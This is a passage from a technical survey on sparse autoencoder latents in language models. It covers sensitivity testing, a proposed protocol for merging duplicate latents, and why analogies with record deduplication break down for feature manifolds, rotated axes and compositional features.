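Even a good description doesn't show where a latent fails to activate. To test for such failures, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, gave GPT-4.1 mini 15 texts that activated a given latent and asked for ten similar ones, without supplying a description. They defined the latent's sensitivity as the share of the new texts that activated it.

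Of 10,000 latents sampled from a Gemma Scope dictionary with about a million, 2,061 met the conditions for testing, and 1,347 of those had description scores of at least 0.9. Yet 82 of these high-scoring latents were active on at most half of the new texts, and 23 on at most a fifth. A user who relied on the descriptions would have expected all of these latents to be reliable detectors.

The new texts might have been poor imitations. To check, people compared texts with a latent's known examples without knowing where the texts came from. They rated 79% of the new texts that had failed to activate the latent as indistinguishable from the examples, compared with 83% of texts that did activate it. Only one of the 62 failed texts seemed unrelated.

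Average sensitivity fell from 0.92–0.94 in dictionaries with about 65,000 latents to 0.85–0.87 in those with a million. It also fell with size in all seven SAE designs tested, including Matryoshka SAEs. These figures may be too high, because the study excluded rare latents and those that often failed to activate on shortened versions of their own examples. These exclusions removed 79% of the latents in the million-latent dictionaries.

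Absorption or sharding would produce low sensitivity, so the test could help to check groups. If one latent is active on six of ten new texts and another on the remaining four, the pair covers a concept that neither covers alone. But adding any latent to a group can only raise its coverage, so the result needs a comparison with random groups of similar size and activity. Cosine similarity would be a poor way to find latents with low sensitivity, because Tian and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.06) between a latent's sensitivity and its similarity to its nearest neighbour.

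### Comparing the dictionary before and after merging

A group's label should predict when the group activates on text that was not used to form it. Texts that should not activate the group matter as much as those that should. A label such as "family words" easily separates stories about mothers from random text. Separating them from stories about friends, which may activate a neighbouring group, is a harder and more useful test.

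If merging deletes or replaces latents, the user should measure reconstruction separately on the tokens where each original latent was active, because losing a rare latent may barely change the average over all tokens.

Interventions can test both merged latents and labelled groups. For a merged latent, a user could adapt Li's output test to compare the effect of removing it with the effect of removing all its original members. For a labelled group, the user can switch off each member, then the whole group, then a random group. If members push the output in opposite directions, the group should not have a single label that describes an effect. If the concept is still present when the whole group is off, the inventory may have missed a duplicate.

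### A proposed protocol

No published study appears to have applied all these checks to one inventory of latents. The protocol proposed below is for a dictionary of about 16,000 latents, and its sample sizes are only starting points.

1. Before merging, write down what "same" means for the intended use. For editing, it could mean that two latents pass Li's output test in both directions. Decide whether sharded latents count as duplicates. Set aside separate texts for forming groups, choosing thresholds and final checks.
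2. Run the merging procedure on synthetic data with planted copies, splits and absorbed pairs, using as many latents as the real dictionary has. Report pairwise and B-cubed scores beside those for merging nothing and for transitive closure.
3. Repeat the procedure on an SAE trained on a randomized copy of the model and on an SAE with a frozen decoder. If the group labels predict activity about as well there, don't count their scores as evidence for the real groups.
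4. Draw 400 latents at random from the real dictionary and resolve the correct group of each. Test the current members, then the 20 nearest outside latents by direction and the 20 nearest by activity. At the speed of Li's tests, the 16,000 outside comparisons would take about five hours. Repeat the search for any new member it finds.
5. Estimate precision and recall with the corrections for sampling. Treat the recall as an upper limit, since the search can miss duplicates. If duplicates are rare, sample more heavily from latents with close neighbours and adjust the weights. Report every case in which A matches B and B matches C but A does not match C.
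6. Generate ten new texts for each of 100 merged groups. Measure how often at least one member is active on them, and how often the group is active on texts written for neighbouring groups. Do the same for random groups.
7. On the text reserved for final checks, compare reconstruction, next-token predictions and interventions before and after merging. Undo any merge that exceeds the limits set in step 1, and repeat the check on fresh text.
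8. Publish the results separately for rare and common latents, and keep the original latents and the undecided pairs in the inventory so that users can reverse a merge.

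## Where does the analogy with entities and relations fail?

Two entries in a register match if they describe the same person, who exists independently of the register. Two latents have no comparable independent object that would determine whether they match. Latents can also cover a continuous range of values, they add up to a reconstruction, and several of them may express one meaning together. Some of these differences rule out merging, and others only change what a match means.

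### No agreed referent

*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) traces part of the problem to an old disagreement over whether a concept is an abstract thing that exists apart from its instances or simply the set of those instances. The paper adopts the second view because researchers interpret latents from the inputs that activate them. It defines both human concepts and latents as sets of inputs.

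The two kinds of set need not match. In one of their illustrations, three latents are active on every tiger, but one is also active on cars. That latent is polysemantic in human terms, though a category that contains both may be useful to the model. Defining latents by their inputs also has a drawback, because two latents that are active on the same inputs would count as one concept even if they added perpendicular directions.

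Relations and word senses also have vague boundaries. No fact about the world settles whether "widow of" expresses the relation "spouse of", and two dictionaries may divide the senses of "run" differently. Grouping relation phrases is still useful because it lets a query find the same fact in different words. But speakers of a language largely agree about phrases, whereas nobody has intuitions about latents, so matches between latents have to rest on measurements such as removal tests.

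### Concepts that fill a circle

A colour or a temperature can take any value in a range, so there is no fixed number of things for latents to stand for. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) studied multidimensional features in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*. They call such a feature irreducible if no shift or rotation of its axes separates it into parts that are statistically independent or never occur together. A place's latitude and longitude form a reducible feature if they vary independently. Days of the week seem to be irreducible. In GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B, the activations for the days lie in calendar order around a circle, and interventions on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B indicate that these models use the circle to add days.

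Four latents at right angles can rebuild any point on a circle exactly, but most points need two of them. The sparsity penalty favours more latents, each active on a shorter arc, so that one at a time is nearly enough. The table shows how much of a point's squared length is lost on average if only the nearest latent is active:

| Latents around the circle | Cosine similarity of neighbours | Average loss |
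|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 18% |
| 8 | 0.71 | 5% |
| 24 | 0.97 | 0.6% |

In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) trained SAEs of these and other sizes on a circle. The loss kept falling slightly as the SAEs got larger, until they had dozens of latents.

None of these tilings is more correct than the others, but deduplication treats them very differently. With a threshold of 0.7, transitive closure leaves the four latents separate but puts all eight, or all 24, in one group. The greedy rule, applied to the 24 in order around the circle, keeps six that are 60 degrees apart, and a different six if it starts one latent later.

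Tiling could also make a dictionary seem to contain many more features than it does. In one of Michaud and colleagues' simulations, a single common feature of this kind took up so many latents that a dictionary of 100 million latents found only 3 million features. But when the points also varied in their distance from the centre, trained SAEs stopped tiling and the loss levelled off early. Michaud and colleagues could not establish which case is closer to real models.

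*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* reports something between tiling and a compact description in SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B. For example, some of the latents that respond to years follow the decade and others follow the last digit, with considerable overlap. The paper concludes that only the whole group has a geometric meaning.

The weekday circle itself may be less continuous than it looks. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, moved activations in Llama 3.1 8B around the circle in equal steps at an early layer. The output changed little near each day and quickly in between, as if there were seven separate states. They then looked for something that the arcs between days might represent:

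- Stating a time of day shifted the activation by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases such as "very rainy" caused shifts of similar size.
- Moving the activation halfway to the next day changed the hour that the model predicted by less than 0.02 hours. Equally large moves in a direction outside the circle's plane changed it by one to two hours.
- Sentences that were unsure between two days moved the activation towards the centre of the circle, not along the arc between the days.

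Seven groups, one for each day, therefore seem to be a privileged grouping, and an inventory could record the circle as a link between them. This may not hold for other circles and curves, because a weekday has only seven possible values. Gupta and colleagues left concepts that vary continuously, such as colour, for later work. For such concepts, an inventory can list the whole region once and attach every latent that covers part of it.

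### Two pairs of axes for one plane

Even without a curve, two dictionaries can describe the same plane in different ways. Suppose one uses the directions a = (1, 0) and b = (0, 1), and the other uses the same axes turned by 45 degrees, u = (1, 1)/√2 and v = (1, −1)/√2. Both rebuild the activation (3, 1) exactly:

3a + 1b = 2.83u + 1.41v

The direction a has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with both u and v, so nothing favours one pairing over the other. Averaging a with u gives a direction at 22.5 degrees, which belongs to neither description. The planes, however, match perfectly. The matrix that projects an activation onto the plane is the same for both pairs:

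aaᵀ + bbᵀ = uuᵀ + vvᵀ

An inventory could therefore store the plane as one entry and leave each dictionary its own axes.

An SAE is not entirely free to rotate its axes, because its activities can't be negative. Rebuilding (1, 3) would require v to have an activity of −1.41, so the second dictionary would need another latent for the direction −v. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) notes that the only exact freedoms of an SAE are reordering and rescaling its latents. The choice of axes may still be approximately free among latents that are active together, such as those in the subspaces that recur across training runs.

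The sparsity penalty can also favour one pair. For (3, 1), the summed activity is 4 with a and b and 4.24 with u and v. For (2, 2), it is 4 with a and b and 2.83 with u and v. If most activations lie near one pair of axes, training is more likely to find that pair. If they are spread evenly in all directions, the average penalty is the same for both pairs, and which one training finds may depend on the seed.

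### Terms in a sum

Merging two entries for Catherine Moore changes the index but not the person. A careless merge can still do harm, as wrong owl:sameAs links have done on the web. A latent, however, is a term in the sum that reconstructs an activation, so deleting or replacing it changes the result of a computation. The loss is greater the more the merged directions differ.

Failing to merge can also change the result. If a user pools two dictionaries and each has a latent that adds 3d on the same token, the pooled sum contains 6d. Leask and colleagues saw the same double counting in stitching.

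Because latents add up, their separate sizes can also mislead. For two latents together, the energy by which Suvorikova and colleagues weight latents is

mean(f₁²) + mean(f₂²) + 2 × mean(f₁f₂) × (d₁ · d₂)

If two identical latents equally share a feature of strength 1, each has an energy of 0.25, but their sum has an energy of 1 because the last term contributes 0.5. Ranking by energy would give each latent a quarter of the feature's real weight.

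The sum also lets users check a merge. They can add the contributions of the latents in a group to get their exact joint contribution, and compare it before and after the merge. A register has no such check for whether two entries describe the same person.

### The right level of detail

Records can also be grouped at different levels of detail. A census counts people, while a charity that sends one letter to each address counts households. But a person is still a natural unit, whereas the best level of detail for latents depends on the task.

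A hierarchy lets users postpone the choice. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) trained SAEs on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single vector. In a dictionary of 131,072 latents for Google's Gemini embedding model, it found 114,762 parent-child pairs based on the latents' activity. One chain ran from food to potatoes to hash browns.

### Latents that work as sets

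A record usually describes one person by itself, but a latent may mean something only in combination with others. Zhang, Lin and colleagues show that several latents can together pick out a concept that none of them picks out alone, if the concept is where their active regions overlap. Merging can destroy this information. Suppose two latents are each active on 1,000 tokens and share 800. Their co-activation is 0.8 if all activations are equally strong, so they would pass a merging threshold of 0.7. The merged latent is active on 1,200 tokens and no longer separates the 800 shared tokens from the other 400.

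Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, tested whether sets of active latents combine as expected. A yellow shovel is still a shovel, so adding "yellow" should add latents without removing those for "shovel". On artificial data, sufficiently wide SAEs came close to this. On real models, they put 200 nouns into the sentence "This is a …", added up to five adjectives one by one, and recorded which latents were active on the noun. Typically 20% to 60% of the noun's original latents were no longer active, and the share rose with each adjective.

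The cause is unclear. A middle-layer SAE could detect about 60% of the lost latents when applied to the model's earlier layers, so the model may already have used that information. Most of these latents had fallen to near zero at the noun, and few were strongly suppressed. Absorption could explain some losses, but Matryoshka SAEs, which reduce absorption, showed a similar pattern. Bolik and colleagues think interference between overlapping directions is too weak to explain the whole effect. In TopK SAEs, some loss is unavoidable because a new latent can become active only if another drops out.

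Duplicate latents might cause some of the loss, which would be a reason to group them. If "shovel" activates one copy of a latent and "yellow shovel" activates another, the set of active latents changes even though both copies belong to the same group. Repeating the experiment with groups of suspected duplicates, and with random groups for comparison, would show how much of the loss duplicates explain.

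Whole sets of latents are not clearly a better unit than ordinary activations. Bolik and colleagues compared words by how much their sets of active latents overlapped. This overlap recovered human categories such as "bird" slightly less well than the cosine similarity of the activations did, and it was almost unrelated to people's judgements of typicality, such as that a robin is a more typical bird than a penguin.

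### Which merges survive

None of these objections applies to merging exact duplicates, which share both a direction and a pattern of activity. Replacing them with one latent that has their combined activity leaves the sum unchanged and covers the same arc or axis. The copies also belong together at every level of detail, and merging them only makes the sets of active latents smaller.

For latents that are similar but not identical, the differences have different consequences:

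| Difference from records | What to do with similar latents |
|---|---|
| No agreed referent | Merge them if tests show that one can replace the other |
| Continuous region | Don't merge neighbours, but list the region once |
| Rotated axes | Don't merge the axes, but list the subspace once |
| Terms in a sum | Group them without replacement, unless the measured loss is acceptable |
| Level of detail | Group them at several levels and keep every latent |
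| Meaning spread over a set | Group them and keep every latent |

Sharded copies are a borderline case, because merging them keeps most of the sum but hides which context was present.

### Do canonical units exist?

Leask and colleagues are unsure, but they argue that finding canonical units would take methods other than training larger SAEs. In the meantime, they recommend that users try dictionaries of several sizes and choose the one that suits their task. Suvorikova and colleagues' work fits this pragmatic approach, since their answer to whether two latents correspond always depends on the chosen similarity measure and body of text.

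Peng and colleagues are more optimistic. They propose that models build their representations from atomic features, and that larger SAEs with enough active latents can find them. Their first theorem assumes that every activation is an exact sum of at most K features out of M, that any 2K of the feature directions are linearly independent by a safe margin, and that all combinations of K features occur with freely varying strengths. Under these conditions, any exact dictionary of the same kind with M latents and at most K active at once must contain the same features. No exact dictionary can work with fewer than K active latents, and one with fewer than M latents must sometimes activate at least 2K of them.

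The theorem's assumptions exclude some of the hardest cases. A dictionary of "blue square" latents that are active one at a time is exact only if blue and square always have the same relative strength, but the theorem requires their strengths to vary. The assumptions also exclude a tiled circle, because any three directions in a plane are linearly dependent.

A second theorem states that a dictionary with too few latents still finds the most common features first. The guarantee is weak, because if the frequency of the i-th most common feature is proportional to 1/i², a dictionary 100 times larger is guaranteed to find only about ten times as many features. In practice, Peng and colleagues found much more agreement than the theorem guarantees. They trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents, and about 70% of the directions in those with 4,096 latents had a match in every larger one. Dictionaries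 of equal size trained on different texts shared 26% to 59% of their directions, compared with at most 15% for principal components, the main directions of variation in the data.

They also predicted that general latents lost to splitting would return in larger dictionaries. In the dictionary with 2,048 latents, the general latent for words that start with "a" was active on only 24% of words starting with "ab". With 131,072 latents, a general latent was active on 95% of them, and the dictionary also had separate latents for "ab" and other two-letter beginnings. The dip at intermediate dictionary sizes disappeared when the smaller dictionaries could activate as many latents as the largest ones, so much of the splitting may come from limiting too strictly how many latents can be active.

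This could help explain why Leask and colleagues reached a more sceptical conclusion. Their dictionaries for GPT-2 grew 128-fold, but the average number of active latents stayed between 35 and 44. The two studies also used different kinds of model. Peng and colleagues tested only embedding models and suggest testing a language model's internal activations next. Neither a match at every dictionary size nor recurrence across seeds proves that a latent is atomic.

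A third position is that canonical units exist but are not single directions. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* argues that interpretability should treat curves and subspaces as its basic units. Peng and colleagues reply that small sets of latents can reproduce the curves for dates and colours through correlated activity alone. This shows that curves are compatible with atomic features, but not that only one set of latents could reproduce them.

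For someone cleaning up a dictionary today, the choice between these views mostly affects where to spend effort. If Peng and colleagues are right, training a larger dictionary with more active latents should fix many composed and absorbed latents, which merging cannot repair. On the pragmatic view, a larger dictionary is only another option to test against the task, and its groups need the same checks as any others.
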